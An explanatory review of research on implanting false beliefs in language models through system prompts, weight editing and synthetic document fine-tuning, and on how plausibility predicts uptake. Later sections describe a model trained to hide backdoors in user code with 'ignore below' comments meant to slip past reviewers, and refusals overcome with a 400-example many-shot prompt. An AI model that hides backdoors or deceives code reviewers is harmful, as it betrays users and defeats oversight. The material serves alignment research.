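# Plausibility and the uptake of edited or implanted facts in language models

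## How facts are put into a language model and how belief in them is tested

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns about the world from the text its developers train it on. Researchers can later alter what it has learned so that it answers and acts as if a false claim were true. Some false claims are far easier to implant than others.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained one copy of Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B on documents reporting that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 (they had in fact rejected it). They trained another copy on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Under ordinary questioning, the first model reported that the amendment had passed, and the second solved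 physics problems with the cubic law. The researchers then gave each model a passage that agreed with its training and asked what was false in it. The Kansas model raised a minor objection to an abortion ban that had supposedly followed the vote, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model identified the cubic law as false.

Claims that contradict basic scientific, historical or everyday knowledge are called egregious facts. They tend to show less uptake than plausible claims, meaning that the model uses them less in its answers and actions. They also tend to show less persistence, meaning that any uptake is lost sooner when the model reasons, is challenged or is trained further. One possible explanation is that the model rejects incredible information as a cautious reasoner would, a policy that logicians study as credibility-limited revision. Or perhaps the model has no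 mechanism for rejecting claims, and the methods are too weak to overcome the huge body of earlier text that contradicts them.

A safety team may implant facts to make a model believe that nobody is testing it and see how it then behaves, or to put harmless nonsense in place of what it knows about making a poison. The main training method is also used to teach things other than falsehoods. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use machine-written documents to teach models about the specification of their intended behaviour.

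### Three ways to change what a model takes to be true

The easiest way to put a fact into a language model is prompting. The researcher states the claim in the model's input, usually in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so the effect lasts only as long as the text is there. A bare statement is a weak form of prompting, so to test the method fairly, Slocum and colleagues had a Claude model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best for the fact in question. Pasting in a full description of a world where the false claim is true worked less well.

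Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, change a model's weights directly. They treat certain layers as a lookup table. When the model processes "The capital of France is", the internal activity at the word "France" serves as a key, and the layer returns a value that later layers use to produce "Paris". The editor finds a layer that holds this association and changes its weights slightly so that the same key leads to "Rome". AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues used, also restricts the change to disturb the model's other knowledge as little as possible. Each edit links one subject to one answer, but a story like the Kansas vote has many parts, so the researchers had to split each story into single-sentence claims. When the sentences had too little context, the model could not connect them into one story, but when they had too much, the edit attached to the surrounding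 words instead of the subject.

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), training determines how the model's weights change. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all assume the claim is true, then train the target model on them as if they were more of the ordinary text it first learned from. Both models in the Kansas and gravity example were made this way, and most of the evidence on plausibility comes from SDF.

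Some methods do not fit neatly into one family. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. The aim was for the model to treat any new fact placed in the tag as its own knowledge, so that each fact would not need a separate training run.

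### The SDF recipe

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the method that later work has mostly followed. It starts from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the target claim is true. In the Kansas context, the amendment has a name and passes 52 to 48 because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect immediately. Such detail makes the claim easier to believe. It also settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether the Earth's year would change length if gravity followed an inverse-cube law. Documents written without agreed answers would contradict one another. SDF therefore always implants a claim together with a supporting story, and the quality of that story varies.

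A language model extracts a list of key facts from the universe context. It proposes types of document in which each fact might naturally appear, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers. It then proposes specific ideas for each type and drafts one or more full documents from each idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas, with between one and ten documents per idea.

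Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a corpus made up only of paraphrases of the universe context. More diverse documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in loosely related tasks. Paraphrases seem to be enough to teach a model what to say about a topic, but much less effective at getting it to use the claim elsewhere.

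After the documents are drafted, a language model criticises and rewrites each one. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision step raised belief substantially, but they corrected the finding in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it and revision was correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision had a smaller benefit. Slocum and colleagues still found that one round was worth doing, but that a second was useless or slightly harmful. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger use, the final edit removes leftover placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact.

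Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on a mixture of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, normally with one implanted fact per model. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or some 20 million tokens about a single claim. Generating them cost around $80 per fact. The researchers froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify what the original ones do.

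The web pages help keep the model from bringing up the implanted content in unrelated answers. Without them, models trained on documents about an ALS drug would mention the drug in answers about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the tag, which helped even more. The model then learns the content but brings it up mainly when the tag appears.

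Other teams keep the outline but change the quantities. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for each of the single-fact models they compared with their own. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of whether SDF can change how models generalise from cheating on their training tasks, used about 56,000 documents in one setting, totalling roughly 200 million tokens. Its corpus had 1.4 times as many documents as the standard one but ten times as many tokens. Anyone comparing doses, meaning the amount of training behind each implanted claim, therefore has to specify whether they are counting documents or tokens.

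### What "belief" means here

It is an open question whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do, but the experiments do not depend on the answer. As a loose working definition, Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a fact if its behaviour fits the fact across many different contexts. Sutradhar and Roger likewise say that a model believes something when it behaves as if it believes it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, which depend mostly on the range of contexts in which the model's behaviour fits the fact.

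A single answer in line with the claim shows very little, because a model can give it for reasons other than accepting the claim, such as playing along. Slocum and colleagues explicitly told a model to pretend that a false universe context was true. It scored well on direct questions, but its scores fell when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger offer a way to measure the difference between playing along and belief. They placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that they had not specially trained. It acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. The other 22% look more like compliance than belief, and Sutradhar and Roger count them as failures.

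*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume a model believes the intended fact after synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They have to establish this the same way they would for any other belief in any other model, and role-play and sensitivity to context can mislead them in the same ways.

A model's responses can depend on context even when nobody suspects role-play. Wang and colleagues also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the inverse-cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but then, when shown both the true and false accounts, it recognised that gravity does not follow an inverse-cube law. Learning which situations produce each response requires several tests, but it is more useful than asking which response shows what the model "really" believes, which may be the wrong question.

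### The behavioural tests

Most of the tests come from Wang and colleagues. They write universe contexts in pairs, one for the false claim and one for the truth it is meant to replace, and generate questions from each pair.

The simplest test is the open question (Open-Ended Belief in the papers). The model answers a question about the topic in its own words, with no hint that anything is in dispute. A second language model reads both accounts and judges which one the answer fits. The score excludes ambiguous answers and refusals. Refusals are common for events later than the model's training data. On those events, untrained models declined to answer about half the time and trained ones about a fifth of the time, so their scores are based on different sets of answers.

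In the two-option question (MCQ Distinguish), the model chooses between the true answer and the false one. For gravity, the options are the inverse-square formula and the inverse-cube formula. Wang and colleagues also used a four-option question that may not include the true answer. It gives weaker evidence because a model that was never exposed to the implanted claim can often guess the intended answer from the wording.

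In the harder side-by-side test, researchers show the model both universe contexts in full and ask it to reason about which is more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Distinguish and regard it as their most stringent measure. Slocum and colleagues call it Context Comparison. The two descriptions match almost word for word, and Slocum and colleagues credit the test to the earlier work, so results reported under either name come from essentially the same test. Unlike the open question, it both draws the model's attention to the possibility that the claim is false and gives the model room to reason, so a low score alone doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

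Slocum and colleagues added tasks in which the claim matters only indirectly. Their standard illustration is the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F:

- **Downstream tasks** give the model a practical job that depends on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications** are questions about a consequence of the fact that never mention the fact itself, for instance what heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
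- **Fermi estimates** are rough calculations of a quantity several steps away. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends in turn on how hot they run.

Sutradhar and Roger use the same three kinds of task with stranger facts. They tell a model that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then ask it to write a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that accounts for the altitude and to say roughly how many metres above sea level the city is.

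A model can't easily pass an indirect task by repeating the implanted fact, but its answers are hard to grade. For example, an answer about bakery safety may never mention oven temperature. For downstream tasks, *Believe It or Not* instructs its judge to label a vague answer ambiguous, which removes it from the count. For causal implications, it instructs the judge to treat silence about the false fact as a sign that the model believes the true one. The second rule lowers scores, so a lower score on causal implications than on downstream tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the claim had less influence. Sutradhar and Roger compute their rates over every pairing of fact and question, without removing any, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Slocum and colleagues, even where the questions look similar.

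## What makes a fact plausible to a model

A claim's plausibility is the probability P that a model gives it before the model is edited. The same claim can be plausible to one model and implausible to another. Many of these claims are very improbable, and on an ordinary scale one in a thousand looks much like one in a billion, so it is useful to express plausibility as log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Log-odds equal 0 when the claim is as likely as not, and with natural logarithms they fall by about 2.3 each time the odds fall by a factor of ten.

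Language models assign probabilities to words, so researchers have to estimate the probability of a whole claim indirectly. Different methods sometimes give different results.

A false claim can be plausible to a model. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, after Llama 3.3's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false version in which the regime crushed the uprising. They explain that they chose newsworthy true events, which tend to be surprising, so the false versions often looked more likely to the model from the start.

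What people find hard to believe is also a poor guide to what is implausible to a model. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) call a claim perplexing when the model gives it a low probability. They note that even complex knowledge is not perplexing in this sense if the model has learned it well. For example, a model may give a high probability to a result in organic chemistry that would confuse most readers.

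Plausibility also differs from how often a topic appears in the training data. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific to California, which is absurd even though web pages often mention the wall. They also implanted the false claim that the last speaker of Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula, died in 2022, which is easy to believe even though web pages rarely mention the language.

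### The four categories

Slocum and colleagues sort their false facts into four categories. Sutradhar and Roger use the same four for 10,280 machine-written false facts in 31 subject areas. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Category | What the claim contradicts | Example from Slocum and colleagues | Example from Sutradhar and Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False event after the cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | In March 2026 the physics laboratory CERN announced a new force that acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the speed of light |
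| False event before the cutoff | Reports of the event, but not basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | CERN announced in 2012 that the Higgs boson had a mass of 122.5 GeV/c² |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Specialist knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Newton's *Principia* stated his second law as F = ma |
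| Egregious fact | Basic scientific, historical or everyday knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Light travels more slowly than sound in air |

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by rules of thumb that roughly track how hard each one is to implant, so the categories are partly circular as evidence. If researchers call a claim egregious partly because they expect it to resist training, its resistance is weaker evidence that implausibility is the cause.

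The categories also combine when an event supposedly happened with how badly it conflicts with what the model has learned, which are separate questions. Sutradhar and Roger describe events after the cutoff as ones where the model has no prior (starting probability) to overcome. But a model that has learned physics should give their new force a low prior, since a particle's speed depends on who is measuring it. Wording can matter too. The text of their Higgs claim describes the figure as well below the actual measured value, which marks the claim as false.

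For events before the cutoff, "plausible" can mean either that the model gives the event a high probability or that the event fits everything else the model has learned. A model that has learned the Kansas result will give a low probability to the amendment having passed, even if nothing else it has learned makes that outcome strange. Slocum and colleagues call such events "conceivable", which is a better word for them.

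Some claims seem to be in the wrong category. Wang and colleagues used twelve false facts, four in each of three categories, with no category for subtle falsehoods. Their egregious facts include the claims that the results of arithmetic depend on location and that a dwarf planet called MakeMake II was discovered in 2024. But astronomers do discover dwarf planets, so a model has little reason to reject a report of another.

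Measurements on two small models also suggest this. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Before any training on the dwarf planet claim, probes gave it a probability of 0.94 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.85 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Their averages for a set of plainly true statements were 0.94 and 0.90.

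Those readings need some caution, because the same probes gave 0.68 and 0.40 to location-dependent arithmetic and only 0.27 and 0.09 to some bad advice on baking cakes. Few people would rank the three claims that way. Either small models represent what is possible in an odd way, or the probes respond to something besides truth. Even without the probe results, a discovery in 2024 looks more like a false event than a contradiction of basic knowledge.

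Slocum and colleagues leave the dwarf planet out of their main set of 24 facts but keep the baking advice among their nine egregious facts, along with a claim that programmers commonly write "ignore below" comments and that most code reviewers skip whatever follows. Neither is as egregious as their claim that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall. The "ignore below" claim contradicts no basic knowledge and would fit better among the subtle falsehoods. This matters because several of their experiments, including those on longer reasoning and on the number of training documents, use only six facts, and the baking advice and the "ignore below" claim are the only egregious ones among them.

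There also appears to be an error among the more plausible facts. Their list of false events after the cutoff includes the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers on 14 June 2025, which really happened, so the entry probably gives the true version by mistake.

### Three numerical measures

Numerical measures of plausibility are taken from the model instead of relying on the researcher's judgement. Three are in use, and the inverse-cube law can illustrate all of them, with invented numbers.

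The simplest way to measure a claim's plausibility to a model is to ask the model. Slocum and colleagues had the unedited Llama model rate each claim from 1 to 10, where 1 means inconceivable, 5 means false but conceivable, and 10 means true. The inverse-cube law might get a 1. The Kansas claim might get a 5, and a model that remembers the vote would be unlikely to rate it higher. An invented event after the training cutoff might get a 7, because the model does not know what happened. The rating therefore depends both on how well a claim fits the model's general knowledge and on whether the model happens to know that it is false. Because the scale stops at 1, a claim with one chance in a thousand of being true and a claim with one in a billion could get the same rating.

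The log-probability of the false answer avoids that floor. It is measured on the two-option questions before any training. Suppose the model gives the inverse-square option in the gravity question a probability of 0.989, the inverse-cube option 0.001, and other replies 0.01. Slocum and colleagues normalise the false option's probability, presumably by dividing it by the total for the two options. That gives 0.001 / 0.990, or about 0.00101, whose natural logarithm is −6.9. They then average over the questions about that fact. The scale on their plots runs from 0 down to −30, and −30 corresponds to a probability of about one in ten trillion.

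For an improbable claim, this number is almost the same as the log-odds of the false answer against the true one. For likely claims, it flattens out near 0 and hardly separates a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.99. It is always relative to the alternative, so the false story about Assad scores well partly because the true story was so unexpected.

Ge and colleagues' measure, perplexingness, drops the comparison with the true answer. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, and define

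perplexingness = −log P(new answer | subject, relation),

where P comes from the model before the edit. For gravity, the researcher could give the model "Gravity weakens with distance according to an inverse-" and look up the probability that the next word is "cube". If it is 0.0005, the perplexingness is 7.6. High values mean low plausibility. Ge and colleagues' own examples are "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog", which they expect to be mildly perplexing, and "A cat is a kind of plant", which they expect to be much more so.

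This measure doesn't distinguish implausible answers from ones that are merely hard to predict. If a model is given "The winning lottery number was" and predicts five digits, it should assign any particular number a probability of about 1 in 100,000. That is a perplexingness of 11.5, higher than for the inverse-cube law, but nobody would find the number hard to believe. The same problem affects any claim whose answer is an unfamiliar name, a precise figure or an unusual choice of words.

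### How well plausibility predicted success on 24 facts

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the rating and the log-probability could predict how well SDF would work. They had 24 false facts, each with both scores from the untrained model and a set of results from the model after training. For each score and each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the plausibility score into a predicted success rate between 0 and 1. Their plots show the following values for the fit:

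| Test after training | 1–10 rating | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Two-option question | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Side-by-side test | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Open question, after a warning that the model had learned something false | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Asking what is false in a passage that agrees with the implanted fact | 0.73 | 0.63 |

They conclude that the rating is a relatively weak predictor and that the log-probability works well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. An r² of 0.6 would mean the log-probability accounts for 60% of the variation between facts. However, the plots label these values r instead of r². If the plots are right, the log-probability accounts for only about 40% of the variation on its better tests and 15% on the two-option question.

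The rating predicted as well as the log-probability on the side-by-side test, and better when the model had to find what was false in a passage. In both tests the model judges the claim itself, as it does when it gives the rating. The rating predicted very little when the model only had to answer a question about the topic. How a model judges a claim may be partly separate from how readily it gives the false answer.

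The weak result for the log-probability on the two-option question is surprising, since the score comes from the same type of question. The result may be weak because many facts scored close to the maximum after training, which would leave little variation to predict.

Even on the more generous reading, about 40% of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the training material, since some universe contexts are more convincing than others. Some may arise because the questions cover details of each story as well as its central claim. Chance in training or grading and other properties of the facts may also contribute.

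All of these values are very uncertain because the test used only 24 facts. By a standard approximation, the correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the rating's 0.18 on the open question is compatible with one from about −0.24 to 0.54. The ranges overlap, so the test does not firmly establish which measure is better.

The facts are not a random sample either. Nine are egregious, and each other category has five. Egregious facts took hold less well than the others, and that alone could produce a good correlation even if plausibility predicted nothing within each category. The categories also differ in ways besides plausibility. For example, every fact from after the cutoff is an event, while most of the egregious facts describe permanent features of the world. A better test would use hundreds of facts and check whether the more plausible ones take hold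 better within each category.

### Connectedness, mutability and supporting text

Implausible claims usually have other features that could make them hard to implant. One is connectedness, the number of a model's other beliefs that the claim contradicts. Two improbable claims can differ greatly in connectedness. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, planets would have no stable orbits, and much of what the model has learned about moons, tides and satellites would be wrong. If cakes baked best at 450°F, little beyond recipes would change. A highly connected claim might not last because the model keeps inferring the truth from other things it has learned, even if it initially rated the claim as likely.

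Ge and colleagues built 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal, and changed one link at the specific level and one at the abstract level. In all three models they tested, the abstract changes had higher perplexity on average (p < 0.01). Calling cats plants conflicts with what a model has learned about every breed of cat, while calling one breed a dog conflicts with much less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of connectedness, though, because a plant is also much further from an animal than a dog is from a cat, which could make the abstract claims less likely for a separate reason.

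Mutability is how readily facts of a given kind change over time. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) studied it with 47,000 queries about 35 kinds of relation. Some relations have one permanent answer (a person's birthplace), some have several (a country's neighbours), and some have an answer that can change (a footballer's club). In the six models it tested, confidence was lowest for changeable facts. Llama 2, for instance, gave its first predicted token an average probability of 0.55 when there was one permanent answer, 0.41 when there were several and 0.28 when the answer could change.

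The difference between changeable and permanent facts also shows up in models' internal activations. Fierro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell the two apart. Their accuracy was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9 on kinds of relation they had not seen in training. Classifiers that used only the wording of the queries reached about 0.6.

Fierro and colleagues then took facts that each model knew well, told the model to imagine that the answer was different, and asked for the answer. Falcon gave the new answer for 61% of changeable facts and 45% of facts with one permanent answer. Four of the other five models also gave the new answer more often for changeable facts. The exception was the original LLaMA, which gave it for 59% of changeable facts and 72% of permanent ones. The pattern largely held when they compared only well-known people and places. But following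 an instruction to imagine something is very different from believing it, and they did not test changes to the weights.

Whether a fact is mutable does not determine how plausible a false claim about it is. Prime ministers change, but a report that a country's new one is nine years old is implausible. A false report that a footballer was born in the next town is easy to believe, even though birthplaces never change. Mutability might still help explain why false events after the cutoff are easy to implant. A new development can be consistent with everything a model learned earlier, whereas a new law of gravity cannot. This explanation works less well for events before the cutoff, such as the August 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, whose result is fixed even though the state's abortion law can change.

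Finally, a false claim may be hard to implant because a great deal of training text supports the true version. Many recipes give 350°F for cakes, for example, while very little text mentions Jedek. Strong support for the truth makes a false claim less probable, but a claim can also be improbable because it is absurd.

The log-probability measure cannot separate these two cases. When the probabilities of the two options are scaled to add up to 1, a low score for the false answer means a high score for the true one. The Kansas claim and the inverse-cube law could therefore get identical scores, the first because the model has memorized a particular result and the second because the claim conflicts with physics.

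Perplexingness works better here because the model can spread its probability over many possible answers. Ge and colleagues report that how well an edit worked was related to the new answer's probability before the edit, but not significantly correlated with the original answer's probability. This suggests the plausibility of the new claim matters more than the support for the old one, at least for direct edits to the fairly small models GPT-2 and GPT-J. However, they give no figures for the original answers, and an answer's probability is only a rough guide to how much text supports it.

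## Which false facts take hold after training on synthetic documents

Wang and colleagues tested whether SDF can implant any false fact or only those that a model already finds plausible. They used the same recipe, usually one pass through 40,000 documents, for the twelve facts in their three categories. The false events from after the knowledge cutoff were mostly milder versions of real news. For example, a Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan in South Korea in December 2024 (it crashed, killing 179 people), and President Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real project was the $500 billion Stargate). The false events from before the cutoff changed an outcome or detail that the model had probably read about. In these, a Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla (she struck it down), and twelve nations bid to host the 2034 football World Cup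 (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The egregious facts included the inverse-cube law and the new dwarf planet.

After training, their main model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the false version in every category, both when it chose between options and when it answered open questions. Scores on the side-by-side test, however, fell steadily from events after the cutoff to events before it, and then to egregious facts. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF implants all but the most egregious facts.

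That conclusion depends on the side-by-side test. The egregious facts also took hold on open questions, as when the model solved physics problems with the inverse-cube law. A model can therefore use an egregious fact in its answers and still pick the true one when shown both.

The evidence for a steady decline is also weaker than it seems. The scores for three categories would be in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and with four facts in each category, a single fact can move the average by up to 25 percentage points. The dwarf planet seems more like an ordinary false event than an egregious fact. If it took hold easily, it raised the egregious average and made the reported gap smaller than the true one.

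Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and R1 Distill 70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. These runs show that the pattern is not limited to Haiku, but they don't show that it would hold for other facts, since they used the same twelve. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had to present each document as the model's reply to a fixed tag, because OpenAI's training service accepted only chats. This format implanted the facts more strongly but did more damage to the model's general abilities.

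Two studies found that false facts were no harder to implant in more capable models. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the egregious facts and found roughly constant uptake overall. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts, only two of them egregious, in open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found equal or greater uptake in the larger models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sutradhar and Roger, whose own method puts the fact in the prompt, warn that more capable models may be harder to persuade because they have stronger priors and are better at detecting a conflict.

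### Using the fact in later tasks

Slocum and colleagues also tested models on their 24 facts indirectly, using practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates. For each fact, they compared four versions of Llama 3.3 70B: the original model, the model with the most persuasive system prompt they had found, the model after AlphaEdit, and the model after SDF.

On the practical tasks, the prompted and SDF versions used the false fact consistently in every category except the egregious one. Both also used false facts when answering questions about consequences and when making estimates. AlphaEdit mostly failed on all three kinds of test. SDF's success on the practical tasks is impressive because they look nothing like the training documents. The tasks are requests to write code or debug a system, with a list of tools and requirements, whereas the documents are articles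 and textbook passages.

For the cake fact, the model might have to program a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe, both of which require choosing a temperature. Success means using the implanted 450°F rather than the 350°F it learned before. The judge is told not to give credit for anything the model could have picked up from the wording of the task.

The estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget is less direct, but in Slocum and colleagues' example, the SDF model bases it on the 450°F figure. Here too, under the judge's instructions, an answer counts as belief in the false fact only if it contains a specific false detail, such as the temperature. A high budget or a general remark about hot ovens is not enough.

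Some false facts also affected a model's beliefs about more distant topics. Training on the inverse-cube law changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, even though no fact in the set is more egregiously false.

The answers about another fact show a weakness in this way of scoring. One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously set their orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, an effect that the universe context calls Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The three altered models made these assumptions:

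| Version | Programmes | Students per programme | Yearly tuition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66 million |
| System prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The SDF model's total includes an allowance for students who drop out and $12.7 million from research partnerships. Its answer cites brain-scan studies and a Swiss hedge fund that exist only in the universe context. The prompted answer names Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring as one reason for the growth of such programmes, but its total is almost the same as AlphaEdit's, which relies on no false claim. Since the judge looks for false details, the prompted answer could count as a success even though the false fact made no visible difference to the total. One answer from each version is also too few to show whether the SDF model's higher total came from the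 implanted fact or from chance.

Plausibility also affects how well prompting works. When Wang and colleagues put the false universe context in the system prompt, it worked at least as well as SDF for the more plausible facts, but much worse for egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues combined the two methods by giving their system prompts to models already trained with SDF. The prompts helped slightly with subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered the scores for egregious facts. Perhaps stating an absurd claim openly draws the model's attention to it, much as the side-by-side test does. Since prompting alone leaves the weights unchanged, the effect of plausibility cannot be due only to how SDF changes them.

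### High scores before training, and questions without answers

False facts about events after a model's cutoff seem the easiest to implant, but training is only part of the reason. Many of the true events, like the fall of Assad, were surprising, so a model that has read nothing about them tends to guess the false version. On the two-option question, models sometimes chose the false version at high rates even before training on the synthetic documents.

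Subtracting the score before training from the score after it favours egregious facts, because a fact that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points, while one that starts at 1% can rise by 99. Changes in log-odds have no such ceiling. In an invented example, training raises the rate of false answers from 80% to 95% for an event after the cutoff, and from 1% to 50% for an egregious fact. If these rates roughly track the model's probabilities, the log-odds rise by about 1.6 for the event and about 4.6 for the egregious fact. The egregious fact ends with a much lower score, although its log-odds rose almost three times as much. A lower final score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the documents had less effect on the model.

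Refusals are a separate problem because both teams scored only the open questions that the model answered, and training cut the refusal rate from about 50% to about 20%. Slocum and colleagues report this for events after the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues report it for events both before and after, presumably because a model often can't identify where its knowledge ends.

Leaving declined questions out of the score can change the results substantially. For example, on 100 questions about one event, an untrained model might decline 50 and give the false version in 30 of the other 50, for a score of 60%. The trained model might decline 20 and give the false version in 72 of the other 80, for a score of 90%. The scoring then makes training look less effective than it was, because the score rises by only 30 points while the number of false answers rises from 30 to 72. The scoring could also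 make training look more effective than it was, for instance if the trained model still declines the questions it would otherwise have answered truthfully. This distortion mainly affects the false events, since models have little reason to decline questions about gravity or baking on grounds of date.

Still, the high scores for recent events cannot all come from lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues also trained models on true news from after their cutoff, using either real articles or synthetic ones with the same total number of tokens. The models learned the new information about equally well from both. Models can evidently learn about events after their cutoff from synthetic documents, and a false event that conflicts with nothing they have read should be no harder to learn than a true one.

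### Pretence and general credulity

A high score may also reflect instruction-following rather than belief. In an independent replication, training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling gave results close to those of Wang and colleagues for egregious facts. The original model, without this training, scored 100% on all four of their tests, including the side-by-side test, when it was told to pretend that the claim was true. It scored nearly as well after a warning that it had just learned something false.

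This conflicts with the low scores of Slocum and colleagues' pretending model under self-scrutiny, perhaps because the instruction was worded differently. Slocum and colleagues also ran a more useful test, describing situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, so that keeping up a pretence would conflict with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, the pretending model now gave the false version much less often than the SDF model did. They do not report the same difference for egregious facts, so the evidence that the SDF model is not just pretending is strongest for claims that were fairly plausible to begin with.

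However, pretence does not readily explain the gradient. The pretending model in the replication passed the side-by-side test on a claim that goes against common knowledge about honey, whereas models trained on egregious facts tend to fail that test. If SDF only taught them to pretend, they would probably keep pretending when shown the two accounts together. Low scores on this test are therefore more informative than high ones, which a pretending model can also get.

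SDF can also make a model more likely to accept falsehoods other than the one it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of the answer "real". The list included genuine things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". For the made-up names, the average probability was 0.008 in the original Qwen3-8B and 0.343 across 25 copies, each trained with SDF on a single false fact. For famous fictions, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063.

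Many implanted stories use made-up names, such as Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring and the dwarf planet MakeMake II. Some of their uptake may come from a general readiness to accept unfamiliar names rather than from learning the particular claim. Training also had a large effect for "orrenite", about which the model had no earlier information, and a small one for Hogwarts, which it had already learned was fictional. This difference resembles the gradient in uptake across false facts.

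### Exceptions to the gradient

Less plausible categories of facts show less uptake on average, at least on the side-by-side test and in practical tasks. Sutradhar and Roger, who used a new set of facts and a much smaller model than Slocum and colleagues, also say that most egregious facts are hard to implant. But a fact's category does not reliably predict how well it will take hold.

The claim that human reviewers always skip code after an "ignore below" comment is a clear exception among the egregious facts. After the standard training, Slocum and colleagues' model gave the false version in about 80% of its scored answers to open questions. Wang and colleagues had already tested whether the same claim would influence a model's behavior. They trained a model on documents stating the claim and told it to hide backdoors, secret weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, in the code it wrote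 for users. The model sometimes added "ignore" comments, apparently to keep reviewers from finding the backdoors, but it scored near 0 on the side-by-side test for this claim.

So a model can act on a claim that it rejects when it evaluates the claim directly. The experiment is weaker evidence about SDF, because stating the claim in the system prompt had the same effect without any training. Averaging the results of different tests can hide this kind of inconsistency. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of the marks that training leaves inside a model, reused five of these facts, including the "ignore below" claim, and averaged three tests of belief into one score. A fact that the model uses but rejects on inspection might score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, which would average 0.55, the same as a fact that it half accepts, with a score of 0.55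 on every test.

Absurd instructions can take hold as well. Wang and colleagues trained models on false information about making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and about breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. The models still refused to help at first. When the researchers overcame the refusals with a prompt containing 400 example exchanges, the models almost always gave the false information. One answer described a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. However, the test resembled an open-ended question, where egregious facts tend to do well, because the researchers didn't show the models the true account and ask them to choose.

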